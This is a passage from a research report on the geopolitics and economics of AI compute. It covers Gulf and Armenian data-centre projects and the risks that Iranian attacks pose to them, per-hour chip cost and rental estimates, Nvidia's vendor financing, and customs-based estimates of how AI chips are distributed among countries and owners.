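The Emirates were therefore named for a different reason than Malaysia and the other four countries, and the Bureau of Industry and Security does not list them with those countries as a diversion risk. The bureau still shows less trust in the Emirates than in other A:5 countries such as Italy, probably because of G42's past ties to China and their role as a trading hub.

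The terms are stricter than Malaysia's in one respect. The exception covers any American-owned company in Malaysia, but only the listed American companies and their subsidiaries in the Emirates. Anthropic was not on the July list, so unless BIS has added it since, the company would need a licence to install its own chips in Abu Dhabi but not in Johor.

### What the war in Iran did to Gulf data centres

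The war began in February 2026 with American and Israeli air strikes on Iran. Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, and in March it damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. Amazon said drones hit both Emirati sites directly, damaging the structures and disrupting power. Reuters reported that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still not back to normal in September.

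In April Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and included a map of the site. The forged Iranian video about the Hrazdan data centre, which appeared a few months later, may have imitated it. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war. The United States and Iran signed a 14-point deal in June, though hostilities have flared up since. In October a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guard warned that data centres across the region could be targets if the war resumed.

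Khazna reports that its existing data centres kept running during the war. It also says the war did not delay the campus, because it had already bought hundreds of pieces of equipment and stored them on site. Jasmin admitted that worried customers had asked whether Khazna was still building. The company needs to reassure them, but the two enclosed buildings support his account.

Six people told Reuters in September that the Emirates were revising the larger plan. The first phase would continue with some added protection, and the rest would probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials were considering underground halls, air defences and blast-resistant concrete. They also considered storing the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that the specifics were under continuous review.

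Spreading the chips out makes them harder to destroy in one attack but raises the cost, because every site needs its own grid connection, backup power and cooling. It would also make the chips less useful for training, but would affect inference much less. If the Emirates mainly want to serve users across the region, several sites of a few hundred megawatts might work nearly as well as one of 5 gigawatts.

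The evidence on financing and insurance consists mostly of forecasts. Kruppa reported for The Information, a technology publication, that the war was complicating plans by Gulf states to spend more than $300 billion on AI. In April the World Economic Forum (2026) expected lenders to charge more for the risk and some investment to move to places that are safer and "easier to insure". This is plausible because ordinary property insurance usually excludes war damage, so owners have to buy separate cover or bear the loss. But the forecast does not show how far premiums have risen or whether any lender has withdrawn. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, accepts that the war has strained Gulf budgets but expects construction to continue, partly because it thinks the investment case for AI has not changed. A state that pays from its own funds can also take risks that a bank would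 refuse.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises an analysis that Josh You published on 10 April. He found that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow the expansion of data centres and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, but would probably not derail the growth of computing capacity. Epoch AI added that only a dramatic escalation would make the war a major problem for the industry. The Gulf had few of the world's AI chips at the time, and the Abu Dhabi campus had none running. The same attack would matter much more if the full campus were built on one site, because its 4.7 million H100-equivalents would be 15 per cent of the world's stock in mid-2026, though the share would be smaller by the time anyone could build it.

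### Humain in Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia is following a similar plan through Humain, an AI company that its sovereign wealth fund launched in May 2025. In November 2025 Humain received the same American authorisation as G42, for up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, and announced a 500-megawatt data centre with Elon Musk's xAI. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about AI and Europe, counts three announced Saudi projects of 1 to 1.5 gigawatts each, 3.5 gigawatts in total. But Humain still needs licences for its chips, because Saudi Arabia did not get an upgrade like the Emirates' in July. A war with Iran threatens both countries, although Saudi Arabia is larger and has more room to spread out its sites.

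### Do such sites extend American control or weaken it?

Mona Yacoubian of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, made both arguments shortly before the war. Forever Wars' *When The War Goes AI, The Data Centers Will Be Targets* quotes her as writing that the United States spreads its AI technology in the Gulf to dominate the sector and gain influence, but comes to depend on infrastructure abroad. She also warned that Iran and its allies, which had attacked pipelines and oil fields, could attack data centres too.

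The case for greater American control is that American companies would use most of the chips and G42 has given up Huawei. BIS can also let G42's exemption lapse in April 2027 or refuse replacements when the chips become obsolete. If Washington had blocked the sales, G42 might have bought more from Huawei, although Huawei could hardly have supplied 5 gigawatts of comparable chips.

Control over future chips does not protect those already installed. The Emirati state controls the land, the electricity and the company that owns the buildings, and in a serious dispute it could stop an American tenant from using them. It also has leverage as an investor in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The Emirates would lose a great deal by shutting out a tenant, because they would get no more chips and the ones they had would be out of date in a few years. An Iranian attack is the more realistic danger, and export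 controls do not protect against it.

The campus adds to total computing capacity if electricity is the main constraint, because Abu Dhabi can run chips that would otherwise wait for an American grid connection. Projects totalling about 2,300 gigawatts are in the American queue, according to The National, though many will never be built. If the main constraint is the supply of chips, the campus moves capacity out of the United States, since each chip sent to Abu Dhabi is one that an American site does not get. Europe 2031 argues that chips are the constraint, because manufacturers already produce nearly as many AI chips as they can. The Emirati promise to finance equally large data centres in the United States would not remove that shortage, because those data centres would need chips from the same factories.

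## How the programmes are financed and who bears the risk

Abu Dhabi can pay for its campus from state funds and absorb a loss. The other programmes depend on taxpayers, banks, shareholders or tenants, and who bears the loss if the chips sit idle depends on the arrangement. The loss can be large because an operator pays for most of an AI data centre before earning anything from it, and the chips lose value even when unused.

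### Who pays and who loses

| Project | Who pays | Who owns the chips | Who gets the capacity | Who loses first if it stands idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT4LIA, Bologna | The EU and Italy, about half each | Public bodies | European firms and researchers, mostly free | Taxpayers |
| AI Gigafactories | Private consortia, with public purchases of computing time | The consortia | Public buyers for their share, paying customers for the rest | Private investors |
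| Firebird, Armenia | Shareholders and Armenian lenders | Firebird | Foreign firms 80%, Armenian users 20% | Firebird's shareholders, then the lenders |
| DayOne, Johor | DayOne for the buildings, tenants for the servers | Tenants, or firms they rent from | Mainly foreign technology companies | The tenants, who owe rent for 10 to 15 years |
| UAE-US AI Campus, Abu Dhabi | Mainly state-backed Emirati companies | Probably G42 and American companies | American companies 80%, G42 20% | Emirati investors, and tenants on their own chips |

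Taxpayers bear all the risk of IT4LIA, but much less of the risk of a Gigafactory. Agenda Digitale, an Italian technology publication, explains that a Gigafactory's private partners must cover all the running costs as well as their share of the construction cost. Public buyers pay only once the site works, so they lose little if a consortium never finishes it. If the site opens but attracts too few customers, public buyers still have to pay for their own computing hours, and a government might also face pressure to rescue the operator.

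In Armenia, local lenders took on much of the risk. According to Ardshinbank, the lead lender, a group of four banks and two asset managers provided $300 million of the $450 million invested in Firebird's first phase, or two thirds. The asset managers also run compulsory pension funds, so some of the money may be Armenians' retirement savings. Ameriabank, which is not in the group, had already lent Firebird $60 million in March (Ameriabank, 2026). If that loan was in addition to the $300 million, Armenian institutions have financed 80 per cent of the first phase.

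The financing terms are mostly secret. ARKA's *Firebird AI factory in Armenia comes amidst a new AI funding market* (2026) lists the interest rate, the collateral and most of the customer contracts among the undisclosed details. If the chips are the collateral, a bank would have difficulty seizing them, because it would probably need American permission to sell them abroad or hand them to a new operator.

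Armenian banks could not finance the second phase in the same way. Its estimated cost of $7 billion to $8 billion is about a quarter of Armenia's annual GDP. Foreign lenders will hesitate because Ardshinbank and the Armenian government both have a credit rating of BB-, three steps below investment grade. They will probably care more about who the tenants are and how long the tenants have promised to pay.

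### What an hour on one chip costs

Companies rent out AI chips by the hour, so the simplest test of a project is whether the rent covers the cost of an hour. For Firebird's first building, at the announced $500 million, each chip costs:

$500,000,000 ÷ 6,144 ≈ $81,400

This includes the chip's share of the building, network and cooling. Five years have 43,800 hours. If tenants use the chip 80 per cent of the time, Firebird sells 35,040 of them:

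$81,400 ÷ 35,040 ≈ $2.32

The cost rises quickly if the chip sells fewer hours or becomes obsolete sooner:

| Useful life | 80% use | 40% use |
|---|---|---|
| Five years | $2.32 | $4.64 |
| Three years | $3.87 | $7.74 |

Every figure is a tenth lower if Ardshinbank's $450 million is used. None includes power, staff or interest. At 80 per cent use, electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour would add at most 37 cents to the cost of each hour sold, a hundred employees at $50,000 a year about 12 cents, and 10 per cent interest on $300 million about 70 cents. These additions bring the cost in the best case to about $3.50 an hour, but they are only plausible guesses because Firebird has not published any of these prices.

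Low use raises the cost per hour more than a short chip life does. If the chips last only three years and tenants use them 80 per cent of the time, the cost rises only to about $5, because the yearly bills stay the same. If the chips last five years but tenants use them only 40 per cent of the time, the cost is close to $7, because nearly every expense is spread over half as many hours.

### What tenants pay

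GPU rental prices rose enough in 2026 to turn a bad investment into a very good one. *GPU Spot Prices Surge 114% in Six Weeks* (Tunguz, 2026) cites data from the marketplace Ornn showing that a B200 rented for $2.31 an hour in early March, which would have covered only Firebird's capital cost. The price reached $4.95 by late April, and *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) put it at $9.52 on 28 November.

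These prices may come from different indices, and other measures show a smaller rise. The Russian-language article *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) cites prices from the firm Silicon Data of just under $5 for the B200 in January and $5.50 to $5.80 in August. The cloud company Nebius raised its list price from $7.15 to $8.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

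List prices are also higher than what most customers pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The same discount would bring Nebius's B200 price down to about $6.60 an hour. At that rent and 80 per cent use, Firebird would take in about $280 million a year and recover its investment in about two years, but at 40 per cent use it would lose a little on every hour.

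Firebird may earn much less than $6.60, because customers on long contracts usually pay less, and those who signed before prices rose may have agreed to a far lower price.

Nobody knows how long the high rents will last. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, from spring 2026, says that six months earlier most observers expected rents to fall steeply as Blackwell chips replaced older ones. Instead, customers had booked all the new capacity due until August or September. The high rents also affected a dispute over how quickly chips lose value. Cloud companies often spread the cost of a chip over six years, while critics thought three more realistic. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that rents were 9 to 143 per cent higher than they would be if chips lost value steadily over six years (Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*).

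That is good evidence that a chip can stay useful for more than three years, but weaker evidence about rents in 2029, because a shortage raises the price of old chips too. An H100 now rents for about $2.95 an hour, four years after its release. If a B200 rented for the same at that age, the income would easily cover its electricity and staff but no longer its full share of the original cost.

The second phase needs higher rents from the start. At $7 billion to $8 billion for 45,000 chips, the capital cost is $156,000 to $178,000 per chip, or $4.40 to $5.10 an hour on the same assumptions as before. The newer chips are faster and should rent for more. The sum may also cover more than 45,000 chips. *Firebird AI prévoit une contribution au PIB arménien pouvant atteindre 10 %* (Amirzayan, 2026) reports that Firebird has started building an $8 billion complex with 45,000 chips and another 25,000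 to follow. If the $8 billion pays for all 70,000, the capital cost falls to about $3.30 an hour.

A site can also stand idle for political reasons. EconoTimes reported that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners in late November to hold server shipments to four South-east Asian countries as Washington tightened its controls. A tenant in Johor whose servers do not arrive may still owe DayOne rent for an empty hall. If enough tenants stopped paying, DayOne and its lenders would bear the loss.

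### Why IT4LIA looks cheaper

The whole IT4LIA project costs about €420 million for a little over 8,000 chips, or roughly €52,000 per chip. That is about $60,000 at August 2026 exchange rates, a quarter less than Firebird's $81,400. Spread over five years at 80 per cent use, the project costs about $1.70 per chip for each hour of use. The €290 million contract for the machine alone works out to about $1.20 on the same basis.

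The two totals cover different things. Firebird's covers a new building and its power supply, but not the cost of running them. IT4LIA's includes six years of maintenance, and presumably staff, user support and at least some of the electricity. IT4LIA uses an existing building and has no loans to repay.

CINECA does not need to earn any of this back, so the value of the computing is easy to overlook. Renting 8,000 such chips at $6.60 an hour and 80 per cent use would cost about $370 million a year, more than EuroHPC is paying for the machine. Many of the start-ups that get free time could never pay such prices, so the time is worth less to them than it would cost to rent. But given these rental prices, buying the machine seems sensible if enough people use it.

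### When a chip maker finances its customers

In vendor financing, a seller helps its customers pay for its products by lending to them, guaranteeing their debts or buying their shares. Suppose Nvidia buys $100 million of shares in a young cloud company, which spends the money on Nvidia chips. Nvidia can record $100 million in sales, although the cash came from Nvidia itself. It also owns shares that will be worth little if the cloud company finds no customers.

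Critics call this circular financing and argue that it inflates demand. Some of the orders would not exist without the seller's money, yet they make the market look larger and encourage others to invest. If the final users do not appear, Nvidia loses sales and the value of its investments at the same time. This happened to telecoms equipment makers around 2001, when customers they had lent to went bankrupt.

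Nvidia supplies Firebird's chips and intends to invest in the company. Firebird's chief executive, Razmig Hovaghimian, also named Nvidia as a customer, according to the Greek business site newmoney (*Τα μεγάλα AI factories της Αρμενίας «κοιτούν» την Ελλάδα*). Nvidia owns shares in CoreWeave, which has already invested in Firebird.

The charge does not fit the first phase well, because Armenian lenders provided most of the money and Nvidia had not yet invested. It would fit better if Nvidia rented much of the capacity. Nvidia has its own uses for computing, such as research and software development, but neither side has disclosed how much it rents in Hrazdan. Hovaghimian also told newmoney that customers had wanted about 25,000 chips when Firebird had 6,200 to offer. That is believable in the 2026 market, but customers who express interest may not sign contracts.

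Firebird is a smaller example than Naver, the South Korean internet company in which Nvidia agreed in July to take a 4.5 per cent stake. Three days earlier, Nvidia, Naver and the investment firm Brookfield had announced plans to raise up to $10 billion for a data centre in Sejong that will use Nvidia's chips (Vedomosti's *В Армении создадут вычислительный центр с 70 000 ИИ-чипов Nvidia* (2026)).

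On 10 August 2026, two days after the opening at Hrazdan, Nvidia announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR. The partners aim to raise more than $500 billion from other investors for AI data centres. Jensen Huang said he had approached only these six firms and none had refused (Gillespie, 2026). No $500 billion fund exists, and Brookfield describes the agreements so far as memorandums of understanding that still need final contracts.

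Roytburg (2026), in *Nvidia found a new way to keep the AI boom funded*, explains how a typical deal would work:

1. An independent company raises money and buys Nvidia chips and other equipment.
2. An AI company leases the computing capacity or commits to using it.
3. The independent company borrows against the promised payments.
4. Apollo, KKR or another manager places this debt with investors, mostly insurers and pension funds.

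Nvidia may also promise to cover part of the loss if the chips are worth less than the lenders expected. It limits this support to 25 per cent of a project. The maximum across all $500 billion would be $125 billion, but Nvidia says it will offer the support only in some cases.

Nvidia presents the partnerships as an answer to the charge of circular financing. It argues that demand is real and that outside investors, who will provide most of the money, will check each project's customers, expected use and cash flow for themselves. Aliperto (2026), in *AI factory, Nvidia si allea coi fondi per mobilitare 500 miliardi*, also describes the partnerships as an attempt to counter the charge.

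Analysts disagree about how far this helps. Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley told clients that it eases the concern because Nvidia's own part would be limited. Vivek Arya of Bank of America said that chips are unusually easy to finance because another operator can take them over. Ben Thompson of the technology newsletter Stratechery considers Nvidia's guarantee effectively a price cut. He worries that the money comes from investors looking for safety, such as pension funds, whereas earlier spending came from technology companies' profits.

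Nvidia's reply is partly right. A lender who could lose money has a motive to check whether a project has customers, and this should stop some bad projects. But the guarantee weakens that motive. It is also least reliable when lenders would need it most, because a fall in the value of used chips would probably come with a fall in Nvidia's sales.

Nvidia also still supports projects directly. A week after the partnerships, Nvidia (2026) announced that it would provide credit support for a campus in Ohio that will use only Nvidia chips and have OpenAI as its customer. It is also investing $1.5 billion in the developer, SB Energy.

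As far as is known, none of this money has gone to Armenia. The partnerships are open to smaller cloud companies, which could include Firebird, but a cautious insurer will prefer a data centre in Ohio leased to OpenAI. A guarantee from Nvidia would probably make more difference in Hrazdan than in Ohio, because lenders there have fewer other assurances that they will be repaid.

### Are publicly funded computers fully used?

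The evidence is thin, and most of it concerns how much computing time public bodies have allocated. By March 2026, CINECA had allocated 38 million GPU-hours to AI projects, a little under a third of what Leonardo's chips could have provided since the service opened. Leonardo also serves scientists outside the AI programme, so the rest was not necessarily idle. The AI projects may not have used all their hours, since a small firm may be awarded 5,000 and need only half.

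High demand for free computing time is also weak evidence of its value. A start-up that pays nothing will apply even if its project is unlikely to succeed, so CINECA could have every chip in use and still produce few useful results. A private operator gets a clearer signal of value because customers stop paying for capacity they don't need. The best evidence for IT4LIA would be the share of hours its users actually consume and how many of them later pay for computing elsewhere.

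The long delay in starting Armenia's 64 H100s shows another way these programmes can waste money. If the machine has a useful life of five years, it lost at least a fifth of its value before it was used. CINECA is much less likely to have this problem because it has run large computers for decades.

Buying time from a private operator avoids such delays, but a government can still buy more than its researchers can use. Armenia has started cautiously. According to ARKA's *Armenian government will purchase computing resources from Firebird AI worth $2.6 million*, it budgeted about $2.6 million for Firebird's computing in 2026, out of the $25 million it has agreed to spend over five years, and took the money from an existing support programme for technology businesses. At $5 per chip-hour, the full $25 million would pay for about 114 chips running day and night for five years, compared with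 the 1,200 or so that Firebird has set aside for Armenian users.

### What a host country earns from foreign tenants

Firebird's founders estimate that the complex could add 8 to 10 per cent to Armenia's gross domestic product (GDP) once it is fully running in 2028, Amirzayan reports. That would be $2.4 billion to $3 billion a year in an economy of about $30 billion. Seventy thousand chips in use 80 per cent of the time would bring in almost exactly that much at $5 to $6 per chip per hour, so the founders' estimate may simply be the site's expected sales.

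The estimate is more plausible than it sounds, but it measures GDP, which counts what a country produces, whoever owns it. If Firebird rents out a chip in Hrazdan, most of the rent counts as Armenian production, even when it goes to American shareholders, foreign lenders or the replacement of imported chips. Armenians' income would therefore rise by much less than GDP. The World Bank is also more cautious about growth, and lists the planned data centres only among the factors that could improve its forecast if they stay on schedule.

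At the prices assumed above, roughly $50 million a year from the first phase would stay in Armenia at first, less than 0.2 per cent of GDP. Armenian lenders would initially earn about $30 million a year in interest, power companies would sell up to $16 million of electricity and employees would earn about $5 million. The interest is payment for taking a risk, and part of the electricity money goes abroad for Russian gas. Taxes on profits could add to the total, depending on how much profit Firebird reports in Armenia.

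The benefit could be larger if local firms use the chips to build something they can sell. Martirosyan, an Armenian specialist, told JAMnews that the country would "gain nothing" if Firebird only leased the capacity to outsiders, but that the project could make a real difference if Armenians became the main users and developers. "Gain nothing" is too harsh, given the interest and wages, but most of the capacity is for outsiders. Armenia's other AI data centre, a 512-chip site that Eleveight AI runs at Gagarin, also has mainly American customers, according to newmoney.

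The Emirates will probably keep a larger share of the earnings than Armenia or Malaysia, because state-backed companies own the buildings in Abu Dhabi. Italy will not charge IT4LIA's users for computing time, so its return depends on what they make with it.

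## How AI chips are distributed among countries and owners

The United States has received about 72 per cent of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022, China about 10 per cent, and all other countries together about 18 per cent. More of these other countries are now installing AI chips, but the American share of new capacity is still rising. Nobody keeps a complete register of where the chips are, and the distribution is different when counted by owner instead of by country.

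### What customs records show

The 72 per cent figure comes from the AI Chip Imports explorer, a database that Epoch AI built from customs records and released in October 2026. TSMC makes nearly all the leading chips in Taiwan, so a chip bound for Ohio or Bologna has to cross at least one border, where customs officers record it. China also makes its own chips, which never pass through customs, so Epoch AI adds an estimate of Chinese domestic production.

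Unlike lists of known data centres, this method covers chips whose owners publish nothing. But a customs entry gives only the type of goods and their value, so an analyst has to estimate how many AI chips a shipment of servers contained, and which model. The records also show only where a chip arrived. It may have been moved since, and its user may be in another country.

Trade records for Malaysia show how large the errors can be. Juniewicz found, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. So $3.2 billion worth of servers were in China according to Chinese records but in Malaysia according to Malaysian records. At the H100's release price of $34,000, that is at most about 94,000 chips. An error of this size hardly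 affects China's share of the world total, but it equals a third of the estimated capacity of Malaysia's largest site in January 2026.

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament on 1 December that "we do not even know who is importing these chips", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He has asked Washington for a list of buyers.

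A country's share also depends on whether chips or computing capacity is counted. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that draws on the import data, reports that China received 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number but less than 10 per cent of the computing capacity. The average chip in China is therefore about half as powerful as one elsewhere.

### Is the share of other countries growing?

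The share of new capacity going to countries other than the United States seems to be shrinking. According to Banyan Hill, the United States received 60 to 63 per cent of the world's new capacity in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. The Indian news site ABP Live also gives 78 per cent.

An investment newsletter is not the best source for these figures, but it is possible to check them against the total. Chip designers had sold roughly 7 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2024. They sold another 13 million in 2025 and about 11 million in the first half of 2026. The average American share, weighted by these amounts, is:

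(7 × 62% + 13 × 72% + 11 × 78%) ÷ 31 ≈ 72%

That is exactly the overall share that Epoch AI published.

The share outside the United States therefore fell from nearly 40 per cent to 22 per cent. A fall in China's share is very unlikely to account for the whole decline, judging by the sales data behind Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. In the first nine months of 2024, designers sold about 3.4 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's chips and the H20, which Nvidia made for China, made up about 230,000 of these, or 7 per cent. Smuggled chips might add two or three percentage points. If the United States got just over 60 per cent that year, countries other than the United States and China must have received at least 27 per cent. In the first half of 2026 they received at most 22 per cent, even if China got nothing.

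The amount of AI computing capacity going to countries outside the United States has still grown quickly, from about 140,000 H100-equivalents a month in early and mid-2024 to about 400,000 a month in the first half of 2026. A country can therefore have several times as much capacity as it did two years ago while its share of the world total falls.

### Counts of clusters, cloud regions and buildings

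Several researchers have counted machines instead of shipments. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that in 2025 the United States had 75 per cent of the capacity of known large clusters and China had 15 per cent. Britain, Germany and Japan, once among the leaders in supercomputing, had marginal shares. A study by South Korea's central bank, reported in 聯合新聞網's *同樣大啖AI紅利...台灣晶片供應鏈日益壯大 南韓卻掉入陷阱*, covered 437 large clusters in 36 countries and found that the United States had 76.8 per cent of their capacity.

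These percentages are a little higher than the American share of imports, probably because they leave out small sites. American companies have built most of the largest clusters, while a country with a few hundred scattered chips does not appear. Chinese operators also disclose so little that the samples are incomplete and distort China's share. The US Federal Reserve (2026) describes the Chinese capacity in its chart, which runs to July 2025, as a lower bound. That chart and several of the other counts use data from Epoch AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be.

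The largest sites are even more concentrated. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the 60 or so largest AI data centres, including some under construction, have about 12 million H100-equivalents between them. Only three of them are in China. Epoch AI estimates that one of China's best-known sites, Huawei's at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. That is roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, or half the average for the 60.

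Researchers at the University of Oxford found 33 countries where customers can rent AI chips from a cloud company, as Mreža's Croatian article *Globalna AI računalna središta* explains. In 24 of these countries, which the researchers call the "Compute North", the chips are suitable for training advanced models. In the other nine, the "Compute South", the chips are fit mainly for running models. The remaining 160 or so countries are the "Compute Desert".

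This census is useful for showing how many countries have nothing, but much less useful for comparing the rest, since a cloud company's list of services shows what customers can rent in a region but not how many chips are there. It also leaves out machines outside public cloud regions, so Eni's HPC7 and CINECA's Leonardo would not count for Italy, and Armenia would probably still be in the Desert even with 6,144 B200s running at Hrazdan.

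The number of data centres in a country is a poor measure of how many AI chips it has. The Stanford AI Index lists 5,427 data centres in the United States, 529 in Germany, 523 in Britain and 449 in China, according to La Nación's *Estados Unidos concentra la mayor cantidad de centros de datos*. Germany has more data centres than China on this list, but China has far more AI computing capacity. Most of the data centres counted probably contain few or no AI chips, although La Nación calls them all AI data centres.

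The most misleading counts mix planned sites with existing ones. Voronoi, a website for data charts, ranks the United Arab Emirates second in the world with more than 23 million H100-equivalents in 2025. That is more than the whole world had at the time. The same chart gives the Emirates about 188,000 chips, so each would need the power of 122 H100s:

23,000,000 ÷ 188,000 ≈ 122

A B200 has the power of 2.3. The chart evidently includes the capacity of the Abu Dhabi campus, which was then only a plan.

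### Armenia and Italy as shares of the world total

Firebird's first building in Armenia is designed for 6,144 B200s, or about 14,000 H100-equivalents. The world had about 20 million at the end of 2025:

14,000 ÷ 20,000,000 = 0.07%

IT4LIA will have about 21,000:

21,000 ÷ 20,000,000 ≈ 0.1%

Neither machine existed at the end of 2025, so the mid-2026 stock of about 31 million is a fairer comparison. Armenia's share of that stock is about 0.05 per cent and IT4LIA's is about 0.07 per cent.

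The world total is uncertain. In January 2026 The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put it at just over 15 million, a figure Epoch AI later raised. Liang writes that the 12 million H100-equivalents at the largest sites were about 27 per cent of the world's deployed capacity in July, which implies a total of 44 million. This is hard to reconcile with 31 million, unless one of Liang's two numbers includes capacity that was not yet running. At 44 million, Armenia's share would be 0.03 per cent and IT4LIA's 0.05 per cent. At 31 million, matching even China's share would take about 150 machines like IT4LIA.

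### Which countries come after the United States and China

Epoch AI's announcement of the import data gives shares for only the two largest countries. For the others, estimates for individual sites allow a rough comparison:

| Country | Capacity included | H100-equivalents | Share of 31 million | Per 1,000 residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | All | 22 million | 72% | 65 |
| China | All | 3 million | 10% | 2 |
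| Malaysia | DayOne's Nusajaya site, October 2026 | 584,000 | 1.9% | 17 |
| India | All, on an unexplained basis | 500,000 | 1.6% | 0.3 |
| UAE | First 200 MW in Abu Dhabi, once full | 190,000 | 0.6% | 19 |
| France | Mistral's Bruno cluster | 32,000 | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| Germany | JUPITER | 24,000 | 0.08% | 0.3 |
| Italy | Leonardo, LISA and HPC7 | 20,000 | 0.06% | 0.3 |
| Armenia | Firebird's first building | 14,000 | 0.05% | 5 |

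ABP Live gives no source for India's 1.6 per cent. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), compiled by an investment firm, lists Bruno as having 13,800 Nvidia Grace-Blackwell chips.

This ranking is unreliable. Excluding the Emirates, whose site was not yet running, the sites and estimates outside the United States and China total about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, while the import data imply about 5.6 million for the same countries. Most of the missing capacity is probably in the cloud regions of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in Europe, Japan and elsewhere. The companies don't publish chip numbers for these regions, so Germany or Japan could easily have more chips than India. Armenia's rank is more certain because no large cloud company has a region there.

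Armenia has about 5 H100-equivalents per thousand residents if all 6,144 chips are running, more than the world average of just under 4 and the figure of about 2 in China. But only a fifth of Firebird's capacity is for Armenian users, which leaves them with about one per thousand. Malaysia's figure falls much further without the capacity rented to foreign companies.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI calculates that the American companies Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That was less than any one of the top American cloud companies owned, and the Chinese share had been falling.

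Ownership is harder to trace than sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* starts with an estimate of how many chips each designer has sold, then uses company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports to divide them among buyers. A large remainder goes into a category called "Other". The database doesn't list where the chips are, and it assigns rented chips to the cloud company rather than the customer. Some chips have several owners, for example when a technology company and outside investors finance a data centre together.

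The 5 per cent for China excludes smuggled chips, which is probably the main reason it is so much lower than the 10 per cent by location. Five per cent of the world total of 20 million H100-equivalents is 1 million. Adding the estimated 660,000 smuggled into China by the end of 2025 raises the share to about 8 per cent, and adding the roughly 1 million that Chinese companies rent abroad raises it to about 13 per cent.

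ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million is similar. A second, independent article reached nearly the same number by estimating the computing power China would need to train and run its models. The writers still consider the answer correct only to within an order of magnitude. In October the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put rented capacity at 24 per cent of China's total, rising to 31 per cent by the end of 2027 (iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026)).

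China's share of AI chips is about 5 per cent if one counts the chips its companies bought legally, about 8 per cent if one counts the chips on its territory, and about 13 per cent if one counts the chips its companies use.

American companies also own much of the capacity in other countries. Using the yearly shares above, about 69 per cent of the world's capacity was in the United States at the end of 2025. The five companies owned 71 per cent, so at least two percentage points of their share must have been abroad, even if they owned every chip in the United States. But SpaceXAI, CoreWeave and others also own many chips there. If those chips make up a tenth of the world total, which is only a guess, the five companies own about 12 points abroad, or around half of all capacity outside the United States and China. A small error in the inputs would change this estimate considerably, but the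 estimate is consistent with the large amount of capacity that the cloud companies seem to have in their foreign regions.

American companies design almost all AI chips. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's chips account for over 60 per cent of total computing capacity, and Google's and Amazon's account for much of the rest. A country can avoid the five large cloud companies by buying its own machine, as Italy has done, but it will nearly always need chips from Nvidia or another American designer.

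### Measuring concentration with the Herfindahl index

Economists often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared market shares. The index would be 1 if one country had every chip, and 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 if ten countries had a tenth each. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of countries with equal shares that would be just as concentrated, which is easier to picture.

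Suppose the United States has 72 per cent, China 10 per cent, and 18 other countries 1 per cent each:

0.72² + 0.10² + 18 × 0.01² ≈ 0.53

The world's computing capacity is then as concentrated as if 1.9 equal countries shared it. Now move two percentage points from the United States to two more small countries:

0.70² + 0.10² + 20 × 0.01² ≈ 0.50

That is equivalent to 2.0 countries with equal shares, which is hardly a difference. Squaring makes large shares count far more than small ones, so almost all of the fall comes from the lower American share. It would make almost no difference whether two countries or two hundred received the chips.

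Two percentage points is also a lot of computing capacity. Out of a stock of 31 million H100-equivalents, it equals 620,000, or 44 buildings like Firebird's first one. Nusajaya alone has nearly that much capacity. The index would count its chips as Malaysian, although the main user is probably a Chinese company.

The rising American share of new chips has had a much larger effect than any of these sites, and in the opposite direction. When that share was 62 per cent, as in the years up to 2024, the index for new capacity was about 0.40, equivalent to 2.5 countries with equal shares. At 78 per cent, the index is just over 0.6, or 1.6 countries.

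Counted by owner, the chips are less concentrated. If the five large American companies had equal shares of their 71 per cent, they would contribute:

5 × 0.142² ≈ 0.10

This is the lowest possible value, because unequal shares would raise the index. It is equivalent to about ten equal owners. But all five companies are subject to the same government. Grouping owners by nationality gives about the same result as grouping chips by location, with the American companies' 71 per cent alone contributing 0.50 to the index.

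### A forecast for the end of 2027

Sales of computing capacity have been growing by about 25 per cent a quarter. If that continues, chip designers will sell roughly 88 million H100-equivalents between July 2026 and December 2027, bringing the total to about 120 million. Nearly three quarters of that total would have been delivered after mid-2026, so national shares could change quickly if the new chips went to different countries from the earlier ones.

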